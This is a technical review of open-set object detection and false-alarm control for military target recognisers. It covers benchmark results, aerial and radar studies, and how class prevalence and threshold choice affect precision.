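Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, doubt that researchers can test the detection of "any unknown object", because nobody can say what counts as an object. For example, whether a car's tyres count as objects depends on the application. They propose a narrower task in which the detector has to find unknown members of a group whose other members it knows, such as animals or traffic signs. This task suits target recognition well, because a user who wants reports of unlisted armoured vehicles can define that group and doesn't need the recogniser to report barns.

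They also object to the two usual measures, wilderness impact and the number of unknown objects given a known label. Each measures one kind of error at one threshold, and the ranking of the detectors changes with the threshold. Published counts include every box with a confidence of 5% or more, so a region that Faster R-CNN scores as 90% background and 6% cow can count as an error, which helps explain why the totals reach the tens of thousands.

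Hosoya and colleagues then compared three specialised detectors, ORE, OpenDet and VOS (which trains on artificial unknowns), with two ordinary ones, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. They added a single rule to the ordinary detectors, labelling an object unknown if its highest class score is less than γ times the second highest. The table gives average precision on unknown objects, averaged over several choices of unknown classes.

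| Detector | Animals | Vehicles | Bird species | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 15.6% | 0.3% | 19.8% | 0.4% |
| VOS | 6.1% | 6.9% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| OpenDet | 33.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% | 9.9% |
| Faster R-CNN with the rule | 34.2% | 15.9% | 20.8% | 3.0% |
| FCOS with the rule | 41.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% | 4.4% |

The plain detectors beat all the specialised ones on animals and vehicles, and OpenDet did best on birds and signs. ORE and VOS did worst, although both used validation images with examples of the unknown classes. Hosoya and colleagues conclude that no method was good enough for practical use.

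The rule works in this setting because the unknown objects resemble the known ones. An unseen bird looks a little like several known birds, so its two highest scores are close. The rule would be a poor choice for far negatives. In the first section, the T-72 had top scores of 2 and 1, and the boulder had −6 and −8. The top two probabilities therefore differ by a factor of 2.7 for the tank and 7.4 for the boulder. With γ at 3, a value that the researchers used for birds, the rule would call the tank unknown and the boulder known. The detector's background output has to reject the boulder before the rule applies.

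FCOS, like RetinaNet, gives each class a separate yes/no output. In all four tests, it was better than Faster R-CNN at finding unknown objects but 4.5 to 9.1 points worse on known objects. The two detectors differ in more than their outputs, but these results are no evidence that an explicit background class helps with near unknowns.

The vehicle results are the most worrying for designers of target recognisers. The researchers split 24 vehicle classes into four sets of six, trained each detector on one set and tested whether it could find the other 18 classes. The best detector scored 18.7%. Scores were about twice as high for animals, where each detector was trained on 24 classes and had to find 72 others. Many target lists in the radar experiments are closer in length to six classes than to 24.

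### Progress since 2022

Specialised detectors have improved, but it is hard to say by how much because most unknown objects in test photographs are unlabelled. *Beyond Known Objects* found unlabelled traffic cones in one popular test set, along with pictures of soup in which it was unclear whether the vegetables were separate objects. The replacement test set, COCO-Open, leaves out the ambiguous pictures and has more than four times as many labelled unknown objects.

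Because of the missing labels, many papers report only recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds. *NEST* (2026) points out that a detector could find almost all of them by covering the picture with a dense grid of boxes and calling every box unknown. It therefore also compares detectors when they report the same number of unknown boxes per picture. In that comparison, its own detector found 20% to 40% more unknown objects than RandBox and 40% to 60% more than OrthogonalDet, another recent detector. In three other comparisons, an older detector mislabelled fewer unknown objects as known ones, but it found far fewer unknown objects.

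*Beyond Proposals* uses Hosoya's traffic-sign test among its four datasets and scores each detector by the harmonic mean of its average precision on known and unknown objects:

H = 2 · AP_known · AP_unknown / (AP_known + AP_unknown)

The harmonic mean (H) of the known and unknown scores stays low if either score is low. In the 2022 results for signs, OpenDet scored 51.8% on known signs and 9.9% on unknown signs, which gives an H of about 17%. Faster R-CNN with the simple rule scored 48.2% and 3.0%, which gives an H of about 6%. The new detector in *Beyond Proposals* had the highest H on all four datasets, with an average lead of 6.83% over the second-best method. This is good evidence of progress on a test that Hosoya and colleagues considered fair.

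A single average can still mislead a designer. In 2022, OpenDet was 5.5 points ahead of plain FCOS on signs but 8.8 points behind it on animals. *Beyond Proposals* calls for separate results for each choice of unknown classes, because some choices resemble the known classes much more than others. *FindMeIfYouCan* similarly sorts its unknown objects into near, far and "farther".

### Open-set tests from above

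Optical images from aircraft are the closest civilian equivalent of the input to many target recognisers, but open-set tests on them are rare and small. In *Towards Open-Set Semantic Segmentation of Aerial Images*, da Silva, Nogueira and colleagues (2020) describe their test as the first for segmentation, the labelling of every pixel. They used 33 aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, with each pixel covering 9 centimetres of ground. The five classes were street, building, grass, tree and car.

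The researchers trained the network on four of the five classes and treated the fifth as unknown, repeating this with each class as the unknown in turn. The network labels each pixel using the 55 by 55 pixel square around it, which is about five metres wide. The open-set version rejects a pixel if its highest softmax probability is below 0.7.

| Method | Pixels labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 55.8% |
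| With the 0.7 threshold | 55.8% |
| With the threshold and a filter | 57.5% |

The ordinary network had no way to reject anything, so it mislabelled every pixel of the unknown class. The threshold recovered some of those pixels, but the total number of correct pixels didn't change, so the network must have lost about as many pixels of known classes. The researchers blame shadows for much of the loss, because the network labelled dark areas of familiar ground as unknown. A recogniser with such a threshold might reject a tank on its target list because the tank was in shadow.

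They also chose the threshold by weighing accuracy on known pixels against accuracy on pixels of the held-out class, which a designer without examples of unknown objects couldn't do. The known and unknown classes probably weren't fully separated either. When cars were the unknown class, a square centred on a street pixel beside a parked car presumably still showed the car, so the network may have been trained on cars as part of the street.

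The filter reassigns "unknown" pixels on the edge of a patch to the class of their neighbours. This removes false unknowns along class boundaries, but it suits large objects better than small ones. In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, a tank covers about 14 by 7 pixels, so trimming one pixel from every side would leave 60 of the 98.

Vaihingen also shows how small an area aerial training sets tend to cover. da Silva and colleagues observe that many of the crops, towns and objects in such images are specific to the region photographed. *From Word to Sentence* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects eight widely used aerial detection datasets. Each labels between 4 and 60 categories, and only one labels more than 20, so a detector trained on them learns to ignore many things that a military user might want to see. The collection's 163,023 images include pieces cut from larger images. Neighbouring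 pieces show much the same countryside, so the backgrounds are less varied than they would be in 163,023 separate images.

None of these studies runs the obvious test for a target recogniser, which is to train a detector on one region, fly it over another with different soil, crops and buildings, and count the false alarms per square kilometre. The traffic-sign test of Hosoya and colleagues comes nearest. They grouped signs that tend to appear in the same photographs, as a substitute for knowing the country, then trained on the largest group and tested on the others. The best detector reached only 9.9%. But missing foreign signs is a different failure from raising false alarms on foreign ground. For false alarms, the 2020 study offers only an example, in which an unfamiliar scene led a detector to report plain background as a train with 86% confidence.

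### Detectors that take their classes from text

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of classes. The user types a name such as "tank", and the detector compares each region with the text. In the notation of the first section, the score for prompt k is roughly

sₖ = z · tₖ

where z is the feature vector of the region and tₖ is a vector that a language network computes from the words. The text vector takes the place of the weights wₖ that an ordinary classifier learns from labelled images. A user can add a target without any training pictures of it.

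This design has no category for objects that no prompt names. The detector still scores such an object against every prompt and reports it under the best match if that score clears the threshold. If the only prompts are "tank" and "truck", a combine harvester that scores high enough will be reported as one of them. A user could add "combine harvester", "tractor" and "burnt-out car" as prompts and discard the matches. These prompts would work as a reject class that is easy to extend, but someone would still have to think of each object first.

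Tsourveloudis (2026), *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five open-vocabulary detectors, without further training, on 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories. The best, OWLv2, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 27.6% and a false positive rate of 69%. That rate is most likely the share of reported boxes that were wrong, in which case OWLv2 found only about a quarter of the objects.

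Most of the errors came from confusion between names. Rewording the prompts or adding synonyms gave no meaningful improvement, but performance improved fifteenfold when Tsourveloudis cut the number of prompts from 80 to an average of 3.2. The starting point for that gain must have been much lower than the 27.6% F1, since F1 can't exceed 100%. The smaller lists apparently held only the categories present in each image, which no user in the field would know in advance. When a recogniser searches farmland for tanks, by contrast, most of its images contain nothing that its prompts name. Adding prompts for non-targets might also make it miss some tanks, because they would match "tractor" better than "tank".

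F1 also varied widely between datasets, from 53% on DIOR to 12% on FAIR1M. Tsourveloudis attributes this to imaging conditions. The class names may also matter, since FAIR1M distinguishes particular models of aircraft and ship, as a target list does.

Training on overhead images recovers part of the lost accuracy. Wei and colleagues used a vision-language model to write two million descriptions of objects in their aerial collection, then trained Grounding DINO, a leading text-prompted detector, on them. The training raised its average precision by 29.5 points on new categories described in whole sentences. These categories came from the same collection of datasets as the training images, so the gain shows that the detector can learn new names for overhead objects, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would work on new landscapes.

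### Street photographs as evidence for overhead images

An unknown object that resembles a known one tends to get the known label, as when an elephant is labelled a cow. Dhamija and colleagues found this failure in photographs, and it recurs in overhead images with new classes of ship. Inkawhich and colleagues' system, for example, was worse at telling known from unknown ships than at the same task on everyday photographs.

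Detecting an unknown object may be easier from above, at least over plain ground. The same system separated unknown objects from background far better when the objects were ships. Water is an unusually simple background, though, and a vehicle at the edge of a wood or in a village street would be harder to separate.

Aerial images differ from ordinary photographs most clearly in object size. Le Jeune (2023), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes*, studied detectors that learn new classes from a few examples, in a project with COSE, a French company that makes aerial cameras mainly for military use. The detectors did much worse on aerial images than on ordinary photographs, which Le Jeune attributes to small objects being more common in aerial images. A rejection method that depends on fine detail will have less of it to use on small objects. COSE's systems also have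 to search images of more than 100 megapixels in real time with little computing power, which rules out methods that run the network many times on each region.

The rankings of methods are the least safe results to apply to a battlefield recogniser. OpenDet did worse than a plain detector on animals but better on traffic signs, and both tests used photographs taken from the ground. A designer can't assume that the better method in either test would also do better on tanks seen from 3,000 metres.

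In overhead images, unlike street photographs, a recogniser can measure an object in metres, because the aircraft's height and the camera's optics determine how much ground each pixel covers. At 9 centimetres per pixel, a seven-metre tank is about 78 pixels long wherever it appears in the picture. A size limit would therefore reject a garden shed or a motorcycle even if the training negatives included neither, but it would often let through a tractor with a trailer.

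## Setting the rejection level when most of the scene is clutter

Tightening a size limit rejects more tractors but also loses tanks that the sensor measured badly. Every rejection method involves the same trade-off, and the best setting depends on how much of the scene is clutter, which test sets rarely reproduce.

### False alarms in 100,000 regions

Suppose a recogniser examines 100,000 candidate regions, 50 of which contain targets, and accepts 45 of them, a detection rate of 90%. The table shows the effect of four false alarm rates on the other 99,950 regions. Precision is the share of reported targets that are real.

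| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,995 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 4% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 31% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 82% |

A false alarm rate of 1% would be an excellent result in most of the experiments described so far. Here it gives the operator 22 false alarms for each real target. The general formula is

precision = s·D / [s·D + (1 − s)·F]

where s is the share of regions that contain targets, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. Because s is only 0.05%, F has much more effect than D. At a false alarm rate of 1%, raising detection from 80% to 90% improves precision from 3.8% to 4.3%, while cutting false alarms tenfold improves it to 31%.

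The Lincoln Laboratory radar prescreener of 1997 flagged about 30 false objects per square kilometre. At that rate, the drone in the first section would collect 100,000 candidates in 34 minutes, over about 3,300 square kilometres. The later stages of the same system let through three of the 905 false objects, or 0.33%, and about 84% of the targets that the prescreener had caught. On the 100,000 regions, those rates would give about 330 false alarms and a precision of 11%.

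### What AUROC leaves out

Two recognisers can have the same AUROC and perform very differently in use. Suppose the first scores 49 of the 50 targets above all the clutter and the remaining target below all of it. The second scores 2% of the clutter, perhaps the tractors and sheds, above every target and the rest below every target. Both have an AUROC of 98%, but the first can find 49 targets with no false alarms, while the second raises about 2,000 false alarms before it finds any target.

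AUROC can't separate them because it gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0 to 100%. The rates below 0.01% make up one ten-thousandth of that range, so performance there can change AUROC by at most 0.01 percentage points.

The next table shows the precision that different AUROC values would give on the 100,000 regions. The calculations assume that target and clutter scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that the threshold accepts 90% of targets.

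| AUROC | False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15% | 14,800 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 2.2% | 2,230 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 | 31% |
| 99.98% | 0.01% | 10 | 82% |

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, and most clutter is easier to reject than the confuser vehicles in the radar tests. Still, most published comparisons stop short of the useful range. The false alarm rate at 95% detection is more informative than AUROC, and it can be high. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 14 classifiers for the 1,000 ImageNet categories on three sets of unfamiliar images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, a softmax threshold accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. On the hardest set, the largest network, a version of DINOv2, accepted between 45% and 56%, depending on the scoring rule.

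Small test sets add to the problem. If a recogniser raises no false alarms on n independent non-targets, we can be 95% confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/n. Rejecting all 1,160 clutter chips that Wise and colleagues extracted from MSTAR would show only that the rate is below about 0.26%, or 260 false alarms in 100,000 regions. To show a rate below 0.01%, a recogniser would have to reject about 30,000 chips without a mistake, and those chips would have to come from a wider area than the one part of Alabama where the MSTAR clutter was recorded.

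### A confidence learned at one to one

A reject class adds a further complication, because its probabilities depend on the ratio of targets to negatives in training. The quantity t, the probability that a chip is a target rather than a training negative, is easier to follow as odds:

t / (1 − t) = [π / (1 − π)] · [f(x) / g(x)]

As before, π is the share of targets in the training mix, and f and g measure how common chips like x are among targets and negatives. With equal numbers of targets and negatives in training, the first factor, π/(1 − π), is 1. A target probability of 95% then means odds of 19 to 1, so chips like x are 19 times as common among targets as among negatives.

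The example has 1,999 non-targets for every target, so the odds that the chip is a target are 19 to 1,999, a probability of 0.9%. The next table converts other values in the same way.

| Probability after one-to-one training | Probability at one target to 1,999 non-targets |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 4.7% |
| 99.9% | 33% |
| 99.95% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 83% |

It is simpler to train on a balanced set and then add the natural logarithm of 1,999, about 7.6, to the reject score. For the tank chip with scores of 4, 1 and 2, this raises the reject score from 2 to 9.6 and lowers the target probability from 89% to 0.4%. Training at the true ratio would avoid this correction, but 2,000 target images would then need about four million negatives, and a network could be right 99.95% of the time by rejecting everything.

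The correction also lets a designer set the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a target is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the recogniser should accept any chip whose corrected odds of being a target are better than 1 to 20. This threshold corresponds to a probability of 99% before correction.

Correcting t doesn't change how it ranks chips, so the AUROC of the target score stays the same. The correction can change how the best-type score ranks them, because that score multiplies t by the probability m of the most likely type. Suppose one chip has t at 99% and m at 60%, and another has t at 90% and m at 95%. Correction lowers the first chip's score from 59% to 2.8% and the second's from 86% to 0.4%, so the first now ranks higher.

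In practice, nobody knows the exact ratio of targets to clutter in the field, and it varies. Over an assembly area with 500 targets in 100,000 regions, a probability of 95% becomes 9% instead of 0.9%. The network's probabilities must also be accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point, because a region scored at 99.9% is probably a false alarm, while one scored at 99.99% is probably a target.

The correction also makes a stronger assumption, that clutter in the field resembles the training negatives. It changes the amount of clutter but not g, the mixture of kinds. If farm vehicles are ten times as common among the non-targets in the field as among the training negatives, the odds that a chip resembling one is a target are a tenth of the calculated odds, so a corrected probability of 50% should be 9%. For a kind of clutter missing from training, the correction may not help. The crane in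 the two-feature example had a target probability of 99.9999998% before correction and 99.9996% after.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a small experiment that shows how much the kinds of negative used in training can matter. A network was trained to tell keyboards from porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the negatives for a reject class. It rejected bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but handled hamsters and mice badly because they are closer to porcupines. Two known types and two kinds of negative are an extreme case, and broader negatives have carried over much better in other experiments. Still, correcting this network for prevalence would have given sensible probabilities for bottles and misleading ones for hamsters.

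### Clutter that changes after training

Sea clutter changes from hour to hour, which makes it a good test of the assumption. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used recordings made over three days in November 2022 by one coastal radar in Shandong, China. Their detectors had one output for clutter and one for each kind of target, such as a steel buoy or a cargo ship. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording of about a minute and tested it on the 70 others.

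One test examined whether a detector's own confidence reveals that its performance has dropped. If the average probability of its chosen label is 90%, it should be wrong about 10% of the time. When the sea conditions changed, the detectors often remained confident while making many more errors than their confidence implied. An operator who relied on confidence to notice the change would have been misled most when the detector performed worst. Error rates estimated from confidence were off by an average of 32 percentage points with one target class and 38 with four, with high-error and low-error conditions weighted equally.

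Zang and colleagues propose estimating the detector's error by comparing its outputs with the class proportions in training. The estimate is the smallest amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two match. If half the training echoes were targets and the detector now confidently calls 80% of echoes targets, the estimate is 30%. Combined with a step that limits the effect of extreme outputs, this method reduced the estimate's average error to 2 percentage points with one target class and 6 with four.

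The method assumes that the ratio of targets to clutter is the same in the field as in training, so it can mislead when most of the scene is clutter. A perfect recogniser trained on equal numbers of targets and clutter, then used where there are 1,999 pieces of clutter for every target, would get an estimated error of about 50%. A user could substitute the field ratio, but only if they knew it. The method can also miss errors that cancel out, such as when ten targets are mistaken for clutter and ten pieces of clutter for targets.

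### Scoring each kind of error separately

A single threshold also does not show which kind of error the recogniser is likely to be making. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish between accepting an unknown object, rejecting a known one, and accepting a known one as the wrong class. Their method, MPRisk, ranks the recogniser's decisions by risk without changing them, so a person can check the most doubtful first.

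It starts from a probability for each known type and a probability P₀ that the object is unknown. Suppose a chip gets 60% for T-72, 25% for BMP-2 and 15% for unknown. The risks depend on what the recogniser did with it:

- If it accepted the chip as a T-72, the risk of a false acceptance is 15% and the risk of a wrong name is 25%.
- If it rejected the chip, the risk of a false rejection is 85%.

MPRisk adds the risks with a weight for each kind of error, and the designer tunes these weights on validation data. For a target recogniser, the weights could treat mistaking a T-72 for a BMP-2 as less serious than mistaking a school bus for either.

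The ratio of known to unknown objects is set by β, the assumed share of unknowns before the recogniser sees the chip. The "mixed prior" of the title divides part of the prior probability among the known types and spreads the rest over a continuous range of unknown ones. Erlygin and colleagues set β to 0.5 in every test and say earlier work had shown their model to be robust to this choice. But the absolute risks can't be robust to it when clutter dominates. Raising β from 0.5 to 99.95% increases the chip's probability of being unknown from 15% to 99.7%, so accepting it would almost certainly be a mistake.

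The MPRisk ranking was tested on faces, whales, voices and text, and scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering of errors and 0 is a random one. On one set of faces, with the recogniser accepting 10% of unknown people, MPRisk scored 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned weights. An earlier method with a more complicated calibration step scored 0.81. The gap between MPRisk and the earlier method was larger when the recogniser accepted 20% of unknown people, at 0.91 against 0.73.

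Tuning can also fit the score to whichever error is most common in the tuning data. On questions from Yahoo Answers, almost all the errors were false rejections, so tuning concentrated on those. The resulting score had an AUROC of 90% for finding false rejections but only 20% for finding false acceptances, far worse than chance. A designer who tunes the weights on a test set with as many targets as clutter chips could end up with a similar mismatch, because false acceptances will be much more common in the field than in the test. The tests also used settings that accepted between 1% and 50% of unknown inputs, so they don't show how well the ranking works at 0.01%.

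If noise or blur moves a known object's features far from all the known types, P₀ approaches 100% and the rejection looks safe. Three of MPRisk's components miss this problem, so a fourth flags rejections of poor-quality inputs, where the evidence doesn't point to any specific unknown object. The fourth component made little difference on faces, but on voices it raised the score from 0.82 to 0.89 at one setting.

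### Real targets under new conditions

Bad weather, a new viewing angle or a different sensor can make a T-72 look unlike the training images, and a strict recogniser will then reject it. A recogniser should reject new kinds of object and accept known objects in new conditions, but both differ from the training images.

The normal model shows how much this degrades performance. If rain lowered the scores of all targets by one standard deviation, the recogniser that finds 45 of 50 targets with 10 false alarms would find only 31. Lowering the threshold far enough to find 45 again would raise false alarms from 10 to about 330, even if the rain had no effect on the clutter.

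*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports two experiments showing that unusual features and uncertain scores can be poor at separating new classes from known ones. In the first, a classifier learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance then separated dogs from these classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the network had never needed features that distinguish dogs from cats. The second used photographs of known classes that showed several objects at once, which can give a classifier good reason to be uncertain. Uncertain scores separated these photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A radar chip with two vehicles parked side by side might cause the same difficulty.

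The paper also tested how outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to have low confidence on sample non-targets, affects recognition of known objects in new conditions. The researchers trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one in the ordinary way and one with images from 597 other classes as negatives. They tested both on pictures of the same ten kinds of object with added noise, blur, snow, frost or fog, and on pictures of them from two other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these tests by more than 10%, averaged over three training runs. The paper attributes the drop to the network learning to have low confidence on a wide range of inputs, including the altered pictures of known objects.

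It is unclear how far this applies to a reject class, since the test didn't include one. Radar results are milder. Inkawhich's recogniser lost only 1.3 points of accuracy from outlier exposure with ships as negatives, but it was tested on targets seen under nearly the same conditions as in training. A designer who adds negatives should therefore measure accuracy on targets at new angles and in bad weather, as well as on the standard test.

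Distance rules have the same trouble, even though they use no negative examples. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, from the US Navy, the US Air Force and a contractor, trained 50 networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles (*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, 2025). Adding heavy random noise to the training images made the networks much better at recognising the same vehicles in measured images. The researchers then applied the nearest-neighbour rule, with its limit set to reject 1% of images like those used in training. The table gives the range over four of the networks, chosen to span good and bad performance.

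| Test images | Rejected by the distance rule | Named correctly, ignoring the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Measured, similar viewing angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Measured, radar looking down at 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | not applicable |
| Random noise | 100% | not applicable |

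The rule succeeded in the last two rows, where it rejected every far negative. But in the rows above, it also rejected 16% to 32% of measured targets at familiar angles, although a designer would expect to lose only 1%. For the most accurate of the four networks, 336 of the 1,173 measured images that it named correctly fell outside the limit. At 30 degrees, the same network named 92 of 114 images correctly, and the rule would have discarded 87 of those 92.

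Distance gave some warning of errors. On the measured images at familiar angles, all four networks were less accurate on the images the rule rejected than on those it accepted. The best network scored 78% on rejected images and 92% on accepted ones. On the clean simulated images, however, one network was more accurate on the rejected images (92%) than on the accepted ones (83%).

Rainey and colleagues also checked whether those of the 50 networks that accepted more images as familiar were more accurate. The correlation was statistically significant for only one of the four sets of radar images, the measured ones at familiar angles, and it was weak even there (0.36). They conclude that this kind of detection can't substitute for a measure of the classifier's performance.

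The 30-degree test has only 114 images of two vehicle types, and a recogniser trained on measured images should face a smaller gap between its training and test images. The study did not include unseen vehicles, so it measures how many targets are lost but not how many unseen vehicles a looser limit would accept. Inkawhich's test suggests it would accept many, because targets at 30 degrees scored about the same as vehicles the recogniser had never seen.

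A designer can reduce the problem by setting the rejection level with target images from every angle and kind of weather in which the recogniser will work. Another option is a separate level for each angle, because the angle is always known on the aircraft. Neither method helps in conditions that nobody has recorded.

### Counting errors in the field

The false alarm figures above all come from trials, test collections and arithmetic, not from a recogniser in military service. A rate measured in service would be better evidence than any of them if it were reported with the number of regions examined and the threshold in use.

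Somebody would also have to establish what was actually there. According to Zang and colleagues, labelling radar echoes usually takes manual checking, other sources of information or later analysis. False alarms are easier to count than lost targets, because an operator who investigates each report can see which ones are not targets. In the example with 10 false alarms, the recogniser rejects about 99,945 regions, five of which contain targets. A random check of 1,000 rejected regions would have about a 5% chance of finding even one of those five.
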